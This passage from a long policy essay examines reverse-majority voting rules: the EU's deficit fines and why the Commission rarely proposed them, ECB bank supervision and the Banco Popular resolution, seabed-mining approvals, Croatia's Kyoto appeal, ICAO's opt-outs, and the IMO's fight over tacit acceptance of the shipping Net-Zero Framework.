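| Fine of 0.2% of GDP | Qualified majority to reject, within 10 days | Fine stands |
| Order specific measures | Qualified majority in favour | No order |
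| Further fine for ignoring the order | Qualified majority in favour | No further fine |
| Fine for false statistics | Qualified majority in favour | No fine |

The regulation would therefore not have changed the result in 2003, when the Council stopped at the second of these steps.

Governments tried to close this gap with a separate treaty, the Fiscal Compact, which 25 of the EU's 27 members at the time signed in March 2012. In Article 7, the euro governments promise to support the Commission's proposals when it considers that one of them has broken the deficit limit, unless a qualified majority of the other euro governments is opposed. They still vote under the EU treaty's rules, but they have agreed in advance how to vote.

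The promise covers the limit on deficits but not the limit on government debt, set at 60% of GDP. The Compact lets governments take each other to court over its balanced-budget rule, but not over Article 7, so a government that breaks the promise by abstaining faces no penalty.

### Spain and Portugal in 2016

The first real test came in 2016. Portugal had run a deficit of 4.4% of GDP the year before, when it was supposed to get below 3%. Spain had run a deficit of 5.1% and was going to miss its own deadline. On 12 July, the Council found, on the Commission's recommendation, that neither country had taken effective action to correct its deficit.

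The Commission then had 20 days to recommend a fine. At 0.2% of GDP, the fine would have been roughly €2 billion for Spain and €360 million for Portugal. But the regulation lets the Commission recommend reducing or cancelling a fine if economic circumstances are exceptional or if the government sends a reasoned request within 10 days. Both governments sent one. On 27 July, the Commission recommended fines of zero, citing the requests, the governments' reforms and a difficult economy, and the Council accepted this in August.

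Ministers who wanted to impose a fine would have needed a qualified majority to amend the Commission's recommendation to cancel it. This requirement, which was meant to make it hard for ministers to block a fine, instead made it hard for them to restore one.

Belgium had avoided a fine three years earlier for a different reason. In June 2013 the Council found that Belgium had not taken effective action in response to a 2009 recommendation, but the new sanctions apply only to recommendations made after the regulation came into force.

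### The fines that governments did pay

In the regulation's first ten years, the Council imposed two fines above zero, both for false statistics. It fined Spain €18.9 million in 2015 because the region of Valencia had concealed health spending, and Austria €26.8 million in 2018 over the accounts of the province of Salzburg.

The Council imposed both fines, the only ones anyone paid, by an ordinary vote. Under the regulation, it "may decide" to fine a government that misreports its deficit or debt, intentionally or through serious negligence, and no clause makes that fine stand by default. The reversed vote applies only to other parts of the regulation.

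These cases were easier in other ways. The Commission can inspect a government's accounts on site, and it has to hear the government before it proposes a fine. Whether Valencia left bills out of its figures is mostly a question of fact, whereas whether Spain made a sufficient effort to cut its deficit depends on what one thinks a government should do in a slump. The fines were also tiny compared with 0.2% of GDP, and paying them did not require rewriting the current budget because the misconduct was in the past. Spain challenged its fine, but the Court of Justice upheld it in 2017.

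The comparison suggests that the voting rule mattered less than the Commission's willingness to ask for a fine. It does not show that an ordinary vote works better.

### Why the Commission held back

The European Commission has more or less admitted this in the explanatory memorandum to its October 2025 proposal on sanctions. The memorandum cites a 2020 review, which found that the reversed vote had increased the Commission's role but that the Commission had "refrained from proposing financial sanctions". Power moved from governments to the Commission, as Seikel argued, but the Commission mostly used it to be lenient.

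The Commission can accept that a government has made enough effort, or recommend a new deadline, as it did for France in 2013 and 2015. If it does not recommend a finding of inaction, the Council has nothing to vote on, and the Commission's duty to recommend a fine never arises. A company in the disputes over weedkillers and genetically modified crops has a right to a decision, but nobody has a comparable right to have a government fined.

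Fear of losing the vote is at most part of the explanation, since the reversed vote made a rejection unlikely. A fine makes the deficit larger, at least on paper, and burdens a population that may already be suffering from a recession. In July 2016, Spain had only a caretaker government, and Britain had voted to leave the EU a month earlier. Governments can also press commissioners before they decide. News reports at the time said Wolfgang Schäuble, Germany's finance minister and usually a defender of strict budgets, had urged some commissioners not to fine Spain.

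Research on enforcement suggests the same, although much of it covers the period before the reversed vote. Nicole Baerg and Mark Hallerberg compared what the Commission wrote about national budget plans with what the Council then adopted, and found that the Council weakened the text more for powerful countries and for countries with Eurosceptic publics. This supports the case for taking the decision away from ministers, but the Commission may respond to the same pressures. Its president, Jean-Claude Juncker, said in 2016 that it had given France leeway "because it is France".

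Frédéric Mérand, another political scientist, spent time between 2015 and 2019 observing the office of Pierre Moscovici, the commissioner for economic affairs. Mérand describes enforcement as political work, in which the commissioner and his staff looked for flexibility in the rules and bargained with colleagues who wanted to be stricter. One office under one commissioner is a narrow basis for a general theory, but Mérand could observe the bargaining that happens before the Commission makes a recommendation, which researchers cannot see in published decisions.

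The threat of a sanction may still have had some effect. In late 2018, the Commission rejected Italy's draft budget and said the country's debt justified opening a procedure. Italy then cut its planned deficit for 2019 from 2.4% of GDP to about 2%. But investors were also demanding higher interest on Italian debt, which may have worried the government more than a distant fine.

### Why it worked better in trade

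Van Aken and Artige (2013), in *Reverse Majority Voting in Comparative Perspective*, compare the fiscal rule with WTO dispute settlement and the EU's duties on dumped imports. The duties are the closer comparison because the Commission proposes both the duties and the fiscal sanctions. Until 2004, the Council had to approve a lasting duty by a simple majority, so abstentions counted against it. After a reform that year, the duty stood unless a simple majority rejected it within a month.

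The change soon decided a case over duties on leather shoes from China and Vietnam. In October 2006, nine governments reportedly supported the duties, 12 opposed them and four abstained. Rejecting them required 13 of the 25 votes, so the duties stood. Under the old rule, nine votes in favor would have been too few to approve them.

In both trade systems, somebody outside the deciding body can start a case and keep it moving. At the WTO, the complaining government can insist on a panel. A European shoe manufacturer can complain to the Commission, and if there is enough evidence, the Commission has to investigate and finish by a deadline. Under the fiscal rules, no outsider can do this. The Netherlands can complain about the French deficit, but it can't make the Commission recommend a finding against France.

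Anti-dumping duties hurt foreign exporters and European shoppers but help European producers. A fiscal fine hurts a member government that sits in the Council and nominates a commissioner, and it gives no particular country an equivalent benefit. Reversing the vote makes a proposal easier to adopt, but someone must still want to make it, and few people in the Commission wanted to propose a fine.

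### Can ordinary legislation reverse a treaty vote?

Some lawyers thought the regulation was illegal. Rainer Palmstorfer, an Austrian specialist in EU law, argued in 2014 that the treaties fix how the Council decides and that legislation cannot change this. Under the treaties, the Council acts by qualified majority unless they provide otherwise. The regulation allows a fine to become a Council decision without the support of a qualified majority, which the treaties do not provide for.

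A 2008 judgment supports his argument. The Court of Justice struck down parts of an asylum law that let the Council adopt lists of safe countries by a different procedure from the one in the treaty. It held that the EU's institutions cannot change the treaty's rules on how they make decisions.

The main reply, in the regulation's preamble, is that the treaty allows special measures to strengthen budget discipline in euro countries, and that these sanctions are "additional" to those the treaty already provides. On this view, the regulation reversed no treaty vote, because the votes on excessive deficits and on the treaty's own fines are unchanged. The sanctions only follow up findings that the Council has already made by an ordinary vote. Defenders can add that the Council can still reject or amend the sanctions, and that it had used a reversed vote for anti-dumping duties since 2004.

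The anti-dumping precedent is weak, since an old practice may simply have gone unchallenged. The argument about additional sanctions is better, but if it is right, the treaty's vote on fines protects governments much less than it appears to. The treaty provides for fines after a government has ignored specific measures ordered by the Council. The regulation adds a fine at an earlier step, and according to its preamble, the amount equals the fixed part of the treaty's fine.

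The Fiscal Compact avoids the problem because governments promise to vote a certain way and the voting rule itself doesn't change. This is legally safer, but the Commission can be less certain of the outcome than if its decision already counted as adopted, because no court enforces the promise. The courts have not had to settle the question for deficit fines because no government has received one above zero.

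### Smaller fines from 2024

In 2022, the Commission instead concluded from its own restraint that the fines were too large to use. A reform of the budget rules in April 2024 therefore cut the treaty's fine from 0.2% of GDP plus a variable part to at most 0.05% of GDP every six months until the government acts. It also abolished the procedure that led to the first deposit.

Under the 2011 regulation, a government could still lose 0.2% of GDP at the earlier stage, which was now as much as it would pay in four instalments at the later, supposedly more serious one. In October 2025, the Commission proposed to remove both deposits and reduce the earlier fine to at most 0.02% of GDP every six months. The fines for false statistics would stay the same, according to a Commission staff paper on the changes.

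The proposal left the reversed vote on the fine unchanged. It dropped the paragraph that the Commission had used to cancel the fines on Spain and Portugal, but the Commission could still recommend a very small fine under the wording "up to 0.02%".

Parliament and Council negotiators reached a deal on 8 June 2026. Bion's *Agreement between European Parliament and EU Council* describes the resulting sanctions as gradual, less severe, "but more automatic". The deal probably keeps the reversed vote, because "more automatic" would be an odd description if the negotiators had removed it. The compromise text was on the agenda of the member states' ambassadors for 24 June, according to the Council of the EU's *Fiscal Consistency Package* (2026), and both institutions still had to approve it.

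One change the governments wanted could weaken the rule. In its negotiating position, the Council of the EU asked for the smaller fine to stop once the Commission proposes the larger one under the treaty. The larger fine needs an ordinary qualified majority. Read literally, the change would let a government stop paying the smaller fine as soon as the Commission proposes the larger one, and then pay nothing if the Council fails to agree. The promise in the Fiscal Compact is supposed to prevent such a deadlock, but nobody can enforce it.

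It is uncertain whether smaller fines will make the Commission more willing to impose them. In 2016 it could have recommended reduced fines for Spain and Portugal but chose to cancel them entirely, so the amount was not the only obstacle. But a government may resent a small regular payment less than a single large one, and the Commission would no longer have an explicit right to cancel fines.

These fines also apply only to countries that use the euro, so Romania cannot be fined, even though the Council found in mid-2025 that Romania had not taken effective action. France uses the euro, and the Council opened a procedure against it in July 2024. Under the proposed rule, France would owe at most about €600 million every six months, compared with a single fine of about €6 billion under the 2011 text. Under either rule, the Commission would first have to recommend a finding that France had not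 taken effective action, and a qualified majority of the other euro governments would have to vote for it.

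## Where else do expert decisions stand unless politicians object?

The EU also uses a reversed vote in bank supervision, where it has caused far less trouble. Since late 2014, the European Central Bank (ECB) has directly supervised the largest banks in the euro area. Its supervisors send decisions on individual banks to a higher body, and the decisions take effect unless that body objects within ten working days. More than a thousand decisions took effect this way in 2025.

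Similar rules apply to rescues of failing banks, to mining on the deep seabed and, under the Kyoto Protocol, to breaches of the rules on greenhouse gas emissions.

| Subject | Who decides | Who can stop it | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank supervision | ECB's Supervisory Board | ECB's Governing Council | 10 working days, or 48 hours in an emergency |
| Failing banks | Single Resolution Board | European Commission, or EU ministers if the Commission asks them to | 24 hours |
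| Seabed mining plans | Legal and Technical Commission | Two-thirds of the Council members voting, with a majority in each of four chambers | Normally 60 days |
| Kyoto Protocol breaches | Enforcement branch | Three-quarters of the governments voting, on appeal | 45 days to appeal, then a vote at the next annual meeting |

### Supervising banks

The ECB's Supervisory Board has a chair, a vice-chair, up to four other ECB representatives and one supervisor from each participating country. It decides by simple majority. The Governing Council, which also sets interest rates, has six ECB executives and the governors of the euro countries' central banks.

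Under the 2013 regulation reprinted in the ECB's *Legal Framework for Banking Supervision Volume 1*, a draft from the Supervisory Board counts as adopted unless the Governing Council objects in time. The Council must give written reasons for an objection, in particular any concerns about monetary policy. According to Banco de España's *How decisions are taken*, it can only send the draft back, not rewrite it. If national supervisors disagree about an objection, a mediation panel with one member per country settles the disagreement by simple majority.

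The governors are not politicians, and EU law forbids them to take instructions from governments, so one group of independent officials is checking another. This arrangement exists largely because of the EU treaty. A 2017 European Commission review explained that the treaty names the Governing Council and the Executive Board as the ECB's decision-making bodies, and that an ordinary regulation could not add a third. The non-objection procedure lets the supervisors decide in practice while the governors formally take each decision.

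The procedure created a lot of work even when nobody objected. The ECB adopted about 1,500 supervisory decisions in 2015 and 1,835 in 2016, and all of them went to the Governing Council. Most were routine, such as whether a new director of a bank's subsidiary was suitable for the job. National supervisors complained that they had to prepare positions on matters that middle managers used to handle. A governor who wants to use the right to object needs someone to read the draft, and ten working days is a long wait for a routine approval.

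The ECB responded by letting its managers take many routine decisions themselves. In 2025, it took 2,549 decisions on individual banks, according to its annual report. Managers adopted 1,395 of them, and the other 1,154, about 22 a week, went through the non-objection procedure.

The annual report gives no number for objections. It records that the mediation panel did not have to intervene in 2025, but this is weak evidence that there were none, since the panel acts only if national supervisors disagree about an objection. Objections are probably rare, because the two bodies overlap. In 2025, all 20 euro countries had somebody from their central bank on the Supervisory Board or attending alongside their national supervisor, so a governor who dislikes a draft can raise the problem before the Board votes.

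A bank has no vote in either body, but it has other protections. The ECB normally has to hear the bank before making a decision. The bank then has a month to ask for a review by five outside experts, whose opinion does not bind the ECB. After the review, the Supervisory Board must submit a new draft, which again stands unless the Governing Council objects. Between 2014 and 2025, the reviewers issued 44 opinions. They found eight requests inadmissible, backed the original decision in 24 cases, asked for changes or better reasoning in ten, and proposed withdrawing the decision in two. The bank can also go to the EU's courts, with or without a review, and banks had brought 13 cases by January 2017.

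The ECB uses the reversed vote for decisions about single banks, which the Governing Council cannot rewrite. The Council kept more control over measures with wider economic effects, such as making all banks in a country hold more capital to protect the banking system as a whole. It can amend the Supervisory Board's proposals for these measures or act without a proposal.

### Selling a bank overnight

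When a large bank is about to fail, the Single Resolution Board, an EU agency, can adopt a resolution scheme. The scheme may sell the bank or split it up, and it makes shareholders and some creditors bear the losses. The agency cannot do this alone, because the EU's Court of Justice has held since 1958 that EU institutions may not give an agency broad political discretion.

The 2014 regulation on bank resolution therefore gives the Commission 24 hours to endorse the scheme or object to its discretionary parts. If the Commission objects, the agency has eight hours to change the scheme. Within the first 12 of those 24 hours, the Commission can also ask the EU Council to object because the rescue is not in the public interest, or to rule on a large change in the money that the scheme takes from a common fund. The ministers on the Council decide by simple majority, and they can act only if the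 Commission asks them to.

The first bank to go through this was Banco Popular, then one of Spain's largest, in June 2017. Its customers had been withdrawing money for weeks.

- **Tuesday 6 June.** The ECB found that the bank was "failing or likely to fail" because it was running out of cash, as the Single Resolution Board (2017) announced the next day.
- **Wednesday 7 June, shortly after 3:00.** Banco Santander, the only bidder, reportedly offered one euro for the whole bank.
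- **5:13.** The agency sent its scheme to the Commission, according to the European Commission's *Commission Decision (EU) 2017/1246* (2017).
- **About 6:30.** The Commission reportedly endorsed the scheme, a little over an hour after receiving it.
- **Later that morning.** The branches opened as usual, under Santander's ownership.

Shareholders lost their entire investment. The scheme also wiped out one class of the bank's debt and turned another into shares, which went to Santander (European Parliament, 2017). Depositors lost nothing, and the sale used no public money.

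An hour or so is very little time to examine the sale of a major bank, but the Commission has an observer at the agency's meetings, and officials had presumably discussed the options for days. As at the ECB, the body with the right to object was involved well before it received the text.

The Commission also adopted a decision endorsing the scheme and agreeing with the agency's reasons, instead of just letting the deadline pass. When former shareholders sued the agency, the Court of Justice held in June 2024 that they should have challenged the Commission's decision instead, because it was the endorsement that gave the scheme legal effect. For the Commission, the procedure is therefore closer to a very fast ordinary approval, and only the Council's silence works as it does under a reversed vote. The Commission also endorsed the next two schemes, for the Croatian and Slovenian subsidiaries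 of Russia's Sberbank, in March 2022.

### Mining plans for the deep seabed

Outside the EU, the International Seabed Authority has one of the strongest reversed votes in any treaty. A company or government that wants to explore or mine the seabed beyond national waters submits a plan of work, which the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission examines. Governments nominate the Commission's experts, and the Authority's Council elects them. If the Commission recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of the members voting reject it, including a majority in each of the Council's four chambers. If the Council takes no decision within the time limit, the plan counts as approved.

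Three of the chambers have four members each. They represent, respectively, the largest consumers of the minerals, the largest investors in seabed mining and the largest exporters of those minerals from mines on land. The fourth chamber contains the developing countries among the Council's remaining 24 members.

The chambers matter more than the two-thirds majority. In a chamber of four, a rejection needs three votes if everyone votes, so two governments can save a plan even if the other 34 members of the Council vote to reject it. China, Japan and Russia, which all have an interest in seabed minerals, have usually held three of the four seats in the consumers' chamber.

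This rule dates from 1994. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had created the Authority in 1982, but the United States and most other industrial countries stayed out because of its chapter on mining, which limited production, imposed a duty to share technology and set up a Council in which they expected developing countries to outvote them. In 1990, the UN Secretary-General, Javier Pérez de Cuéllar, began informal talks to meet these objections. The talks became urgent in 1993, when it was clear that the Convention would soon have enough ratifications to come into force, possibly without most of the countries able to pay for seabed mining.

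The resulting agreement overrides the original chapter wherever the two conflict. It removed the production limits and the duty to share technology, and gave the chambers a say in the Council's decisions. It also reserved a seat in the consumers' chamber for the country with the largest economy in 1994, the United States.

The 1982 text already had an even stronger reversed vote on mining plans. If the experts recommended a plan and a government objected, the plan went to conciliation. It then stood unless the Council, excluding the applicant's own government, rejected it by consensus. So the 1994 agreement mainly gave industrial countries influence over everything else the Council does, since they could already get recommended plans past it.

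Most industrial countries then joined. The United States signed the agreement in July 1994, but the Senate has never voted on it, and the seat reserved for the United States has gone unused. Opponents in the Senate object to an international body controlling the seabed and collecting royalties from American companies, whatever its voting rule. The 1994 terms could therefore satisfy American negotiators and still fail in the Senate, where 34 votes can block a treaty.

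The Council has issued about 30 exploration contracts and is not known to have rejected an exploration plan that the experts recommended. But exploration does little damage, and the only thing other countries lose is the right to explore the same area. At the start of 2026, the Council had not yet approved any plan for commercial mining.

The governments have been unable to agree on the regulations for commercial mining, which the Council adopts by positive consensus, as WTO members do with new trade rules. In 2021, Nauru tried to force a decision by invoking a clause that gave the Council two years to finish the regulations, after which it would have to consider a mining plan without them. The Council missed that deadline in July 2023. It responded that mining should not begin until it had adopted the regulations, and then missed its own target of July 2025.

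About 40 governments now want a ban, a moratorium or a pause. If the experts ever recommended a mining plan, those governments would struggle to assemble a majority against it in all four chambers. They can hold up the regulations much more easily.

The United States has begun to bypass the Authority. In April 2025, President Trump ordered officials to speed up mining permits under a 1980 American law, and a subsidiary of The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, applied within days for a permit to mine in the Pacific. In January 2026, the American ocean agency let companies apply for exploration and mining rights together, and the subsidiary filed a new application. The Authority's Council has no vote on these permits because the United States is not a member.

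### Croatia's appeal under the Kyoto Protocol

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the greenhouse gas emissions of industrial countries. Its enforcement branch, a panel of ten specialists, decided whether a country had broken the rules. If they could not agree, a decision needed three-quarters of the votes, including a majority of the members from industrial countries and a majority of those from developing countries.

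A country could appeal to the annual meeting of the Protocol's member governments, but only on the ground that the panel had denied it due process. The panel's decision stood during the appeal. If three-quarters of the governments present and voting overrode it, the case went back to the panel. Climate Action Network (2021), an alliance of environmental groups, describes the right of appeal as a significant concession to developing countries, which did not want the panel to be fully independent of governments. Those countries had no emission limits, so they may have been thinking of later treaties that would bind them too.

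Croatia lodged the only known appeal. Its emission limit was based on its 1990 emissions of 31.7 million tonnes. But Croatia was then part of Yugoslavia and got much of its electricity from power plants in other republics that are now separate countries. In 2006, the members of the UN's climate convention, the Protocol's parent treaty, let it add 3.5 million tonnes (11%) to the 1990 figure. The enforcement branch decided in November 2009 that this permission applied only under the convention, so Croatia had miscalculated its limit under the Protocol.

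Croatia appealed on 14 January 2010, a day before the deadline. In the appeal, reproduced in the UN climate secretariat's *Appeal by Croatia against a final decision of the enforcement branch* (UNFCCC, 2010), Croatia argued that the panel had misread both treaties and treated it unfairly. It said that six other countries had received flexibility under the convention, and that the Protocol's bodies had accepted this without further approval. The panel had replied that equal treatment was outside its mandate.

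The comparison is imperfect because most of the six had used a starting year other than 1990, while Croatia had added emissions from plants outside its borders. But it seems wrong for a body that penalises governments to leave equal treatment to others. It is also doubtful that most of Croatia's arguments were about due process, the only permitted ground for an appeal.

The governments never voted. Their first chance was the Cancún meeting in late 2010, which did not settle the matter. An override would have been hard to get because the UN climate conferences have never agreed on general voting rules and work by consensus. In the meantime, Croatia could not take part in the Protocol's carbon markets (IISD, 2011). It also had to submit, by 2 March 2010, a plan to correct the breach.

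Croatia withdrew the appeal in a letter of 14 July 2011 (UNFCCC, 2011). Two weeks earlier, it had finished negotiating its entry into the EU, which may have influenced its decision to withdraw. Climate Case Chart's *Non-compliance procedure of Croatia under the Kyoto Protocol* records that Croatia's plan dropped its disagreement with the expert reviewers and asked to regain access to the markets. The plan did not meet every requirement, but the panel accepted it as likely to fix the breach.

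### Why these rules caused so little conflict

Shared law and courts partly explain why the rule works for banks. Whoever loses can challenge the decision before judges whom all the governments already accept, so the governors and commissioners do not have to act as a court of appeal. But the EU's budget rules operate under the same courts, and no government has ever paid a fine for its deficit.

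Whom a decision hurts seems to matter more. An ECB decision usually hurts a bank or a would-be director, and Banco Popular's scheme imposed losses on investors. None of them had a seat in the body that could object, whereas a government facing a deficit fine does. Croatia was also a government, but a small one that wanted access to the carbon markets, which the Protocol controlled.

Narrow questions help too. Nearly half of the ECB's decisions in 2025 concerned whether someone was fit to run a bank, and few central bank governors have strong views on that. Banco Popular was plainly running out of cash. But a question can be broader than it looks. Nobody disputed that Croatia had emitted 31.7 million tonnes, but the argument was about whether one group of governments could change a number that another group's treaty relied on. This legal question had political consequences, and the panel told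 Croatia to take the matter back to the governments.

The governments involved also had little reason to fight each other. If Banco Popular had collapsed in disorder, Spain and Portugal would have suffered most, but no other euro country would have gained. Seabed exploration likewise threatened no government's interests as long as nobody was close to mining. Now that companies want to start mining, governments disagree about the environment, royalties and who controls the minerals, and the reversed vote has not settled these disputes.

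The smooth record therefore shows what happens when hardly anyone powerful wants to stop a decision. Countries with more at stake did not try to win the vote. Canada, for example, had emissions far above its Kyoto limit, and its environment minister said that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011, Canada gave notice that it would leave the Protocol, so the enforcement branch never ruled on whether it had met its target.

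## Is it enough to let each state opt out?

Canada avoided a ruling on its emissions by leaving the Kyoto Protocol. Many technical treaties let a state opt out of individual rules without leaving the treaty, and civil aviation has combined this opt-out with a reverse-majority rule since the 1940s.

### Aviation has both safeguards

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, writes standards on pilot licences, runway lights, aircraft noise and many other subjects, which appear in 19 annexes to the Chicago Convention of 1944. ICAO's Council has 36 member governments and needs a two-thirds vote, or 24, to adopt or amend an annex. Under Article 90 of the Convention, the text then goes to all member states and takes effect after three months, or later if the Council allows more time, unless a majority of them register disapproval. ICAO has 193 members, so 97 must register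 disapproval to block the text, and governments that do not respond don't count towards the 97.

There is no known case of a majority disapproving, probably because of Article 38. Under that article, a government that cannot or does not want to follow a standard files a difference, which is a notice telling ICAO how its own rules differ. For an amendment, it must do so within 60 days of adoption. It does not need anyone's permission, and ICAO passes the notice on to the other members. A government that can opt out this way has little reason to persuade 96 others to join it in disapproving.

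Most differences do little harm if other countries know about them. American air traffic controllers, for example, give pilots the air pressure in inches of mercury, while the international standard is hectopascals. A crew could misjudge its height by confusing the two, but it can set its instruments correctly if it has read the notice of the difference.

The Convention also limits what a government gains by opting out. Other countries can refuse to recognise its pilots' licences and its aircraft's safety certificates if these fall below ICAO's minimum standards, so they may turn away its airlines if it lowers its requirements. No government can opt out over the high seas, where Article 12 applies ICAO's rules of the air to everyone. Two aircraft approaching each other there need to follow the same rule about which way to turn.

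The system depends on governments reporting their differences, and many do not. The United States publishes a list that runs to dozens of pages, but a short list from another country may mean only that nobody there has compared its law with the annexes. ICAO has audited national safety authorities since 1999 and has repeatedly found that governments lack a working procedure for identifying and reporting differences. In recent years the average country has met a little under 70% of the audit requirements. That score measures how well a government supervises aviation, not how many standards the country breaks, but it suggests that unreported differences are common. They are more dangerous than reported ones because foreign pilots assume that the standard applies.

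Large states have used Article 38 for political reasons too. In 2018, ICAO's Council adopted an annex under which airlines offset growth in their emissions from international flights by paying for emission cuts elsewhere. EU governments filed differences because they wanted to keep the price that EU law already put on emissions from flights within Europe. China, which objected to parts of the scheme, reportedly filed a difference as well. The annex still took effect on schedule.

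Offsetting is voluntary for governments until the end of 2026, and China and India have stayed out. Their absence has a wider effect than most differences, because the scheme covers a route only if the countries at both ends take part. A British airline, for example, does not have to offset its flights to Beijing. This is fair to competing airlines, but each large country that stays out also removes some of other countries' emissions from the scheme. The next phase, which starts in January 2027, is supposed to be compulsory for most countries with large airlines, but they could still file differences.

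### Tacit acceptance at sea

Shipping treaties once had the opposite problem. Amendments took effect only after two-thirds of the parties had formally accepted them, and many governments never acted. IMO's *1971 (Tanks) Amendments to the International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution*, which would have limited the size of oil tankers' tanks, are still listed as not in force more than 50 years later. A new treaty replaced the old one before enough governments had accepted the amendments.

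In the 1970s, members of what is now the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, switched to tacit acceptance for most technical rules. The two main treaties, SOLAS (on safety at sea) and MARPOL (on pollution from ships), use similar procedures. A committee adopts an amendment by two-thirds of the parties present and voting. The amendment counts as accepted on a set date unless enough parties object, and enters into force six months after that date.

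The safety treaty, reprinted in South Africa's *Merchant Shipping Act, 1951*, normally gives parties two years to object to an amendment, though the committee can shorten this to one. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objecting parties have at least half of the world's merchant tonnage. The pollution treaty, in the *Marine Pollution (Prevention of Pollution from Ships) Act, 1986*, allows at least ten months for objections. It has the same tonnage rule, but objections from exactly a third of the parties are enough to stop an amendment.

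About 108 countries are party to the part of MARPOL that covers air pollution, so 36 objections would stop an amendment to it. Under the tonnage rule, a handful of governments could also block an amendment that every other country wanted. Liberia, Panama and the Marshall Islands register more than 40% of the world's fleet between them, mostly for foreign owners, and would need the support of only one or two other countries with large registries. The United States could do little under this rule because its registry is tiny.

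The procedure normally attracts no attention. For example, when the committee decided that ships should report how much fuel they burn, an IMO resolution set 1 September 2017 as the date the amendment would count as accepted. No group of states is known to have stopped an amendment by objecting.

A single government can also opt out of a SOLAS amendment by objecting in time, but the other parties then no longer have to recognise its ships' safety certificates on that point. A government that only needs more time can instead give notice that it will not apply the amendment for up to a year, and the others must keep recognising its certificates during that period.

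### The Net-Zero Framework

In April 2025, IMO members approved a draft amendment to MARPOL called the Net-Zero Framework, which would put a price on greenhouse gas emissions from ships of more than 5,000 gross tonnage, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net-Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year*. Ships would have to reduce their emissions per unit of energy each year. There would be two targets, and a ship would pay $100 per tonne for emissions between the stricter target and the looser one, and $380 per tonne for emissions above the looser one. The payments would raise an estimated $11–12 billion a year at first, for a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries.

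Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero* gives the April vote as 63 in favour and 16 against, with 24 abstentions. The American delegation was absent. The members planned to adopt the amendment at a special session in October and have it enter into force in 2027.

The Trump administration called the charge a "global carbon tax on Americans." Before and during the October session, it threatened supporting countries with visa restrictions for their sailors, fees on their ships in American ports, tariffs, and sanctions on individual officials. Anita Mäkinen, a Finnish delegate, told Dialogue Earth that American lobbying focused on small island states and countries with large ship registries.

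On 15 October 2025, the United States proposed replacing tacit acceptance with explicit acceptance, as Wittels (2025) reported in *Washington Moves to Weaken IMO Climate Plan with Last-Minute Rule Change*. MARPOL allows this: when the committee adopts an amendment to an annex, it can decide that the amendment will need formal acceptance by two-thirds of the parties, together holding at least half of world tonnage. MARPOL's article on amendments does not specify the majority needed for that decision.

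The April vote shows how much depended on this choice. The table applies it to 108 parties, leaving tonnage aside.

| Step | What the rule requires | Result with 63 for, 16 against, 24 abstaining |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | Two-thirds of those voting, or 53 of 79 | Passes |
| Tacit acceptance | 36 objections to stop it | Enters into force, because 16 objections are too few |
| Explicit acceptance | 72 acceptances | Fails, because 63 acceptances are too few |

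Under explicit acceptance, the 24 abstaining governments could have stopped the framework by doing nothing, whereas under tacit acceptance at least 20 of them would have had to send in an objection.

The United States argued that a measure this divisive needed a slower procedure and that its supporters were using tacit acceptance to stifle debate, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. The argument has some merit, because tacit acceptance exists so that governments can update technical rules without going back to parliament each time, and a charge that raises billions of dollars is normally a matter for parliaments. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, wants to keep tacit acceptance, but its *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) acknowledges that the framework went far beyond an ordinary amendment.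 Several governments had earlier doubted whether MARPOL could contain such a charge, but IMO's lawyers advised that it could if the parties agreed.

Supporters answered that nobody had questioned tacit acceptance until that Wednesday. The draft also contained fixed dates based on tacit acceptance. With explicit acceptance, some requirements might have been due to start before the amendment entered into force. Brazil's delegate said that explicit acceptance "sometimes simply does not work", and India called the existing procedure crucial. Most countries that spoke agreed with them. China, which had sided with the framework's supporters in a vote the day before, appeared to favour the change.

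The committee never voted on the American proposal. On Friday, Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Kenya voted for the delay, although India and Kenya had defended tacit acceptance two days earlier. Greece and Cyprus, which have large fleets, abstained.

A reversed vote on acceptance could not help the framework, because the committee first had to adopt it. Opponents blocked adoption with a motion to adjourn, which needed only a simple majority and passed with 57 votes, so they did not have to find 36 governments willing to object in writing.

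Other concerns besides American pressure contributed to the result. Delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea wanted to know how the fund would share out its money, and feared higher prices for imported food. Tristan Smith, a professor at University College London who favours decarbonising shipping, considered these worries legitimate. His group had estimated that transport costs might rise by about 5% in 2028 and by at least 20% by 2035.

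### Why the United States did not simply opt out

Even under tacit acceptance, the United States could have declared that it did not accept the amendment. Under MARPOL, it would then have counted as a non-party for that amendment only. But the treaty also requires parties to treat ships from non-parties no more favourably than their own, so an American ship calling at Rotterdam would still have had to meet the fuel standard.

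Few of the ships that carry American trade fly the American flag. If Liberia accepted the amendment, a Liberian ship taking grain from New Orleans to Europe would owe the charge despite an American opt-out, and its owner would presumably pass on the cost. An opt-out would have covered very little of what the administration objected to, so the administration had to stop the amendment for everyone.

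In aviation, by contrast, filing a difference usually gives a government what it wants. A right to opt out takes pressure off a collective vote only if using it lets the government escape the rule's effects.

### The second delay

The United States continued its campaign in March 2026 with a submission asking the IMO to end consideration of the framework, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). It also demanded explicit acceptance for any agreement. A passage in Shipping Telegraph's *US wants IMO to scrap Net-Zero Framework after formal submission* calls tacit acceptance "not appropriate given the magnitude of the issue". Lloyd's List's *Yes to diesel and LNG, no to any carbon tax* lists explicit acceptance among the American terms for a replacement deal, along with no carbon tax and no international green fund.

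The committee left the framework unchanged at its spring meeting. In September, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026), observers thought that at least two-thirds of governments supported central pricing. Adoption would need roughly that share, but some of those governments might have hesitated to vote for a particular text while facing American threats. In November, a working group ended without agreeing on a draft, and several delegations argued that mandatory payments did not belong in MARPOL's air pollution annex.

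The IMO had reserved Friday 4 December to resume the special session and possibly adopt the framework. At the start of the week it gave that day to the regular committee instead, so there would be no adoption vote, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week as IMO Extends MEPC 85* (2026).

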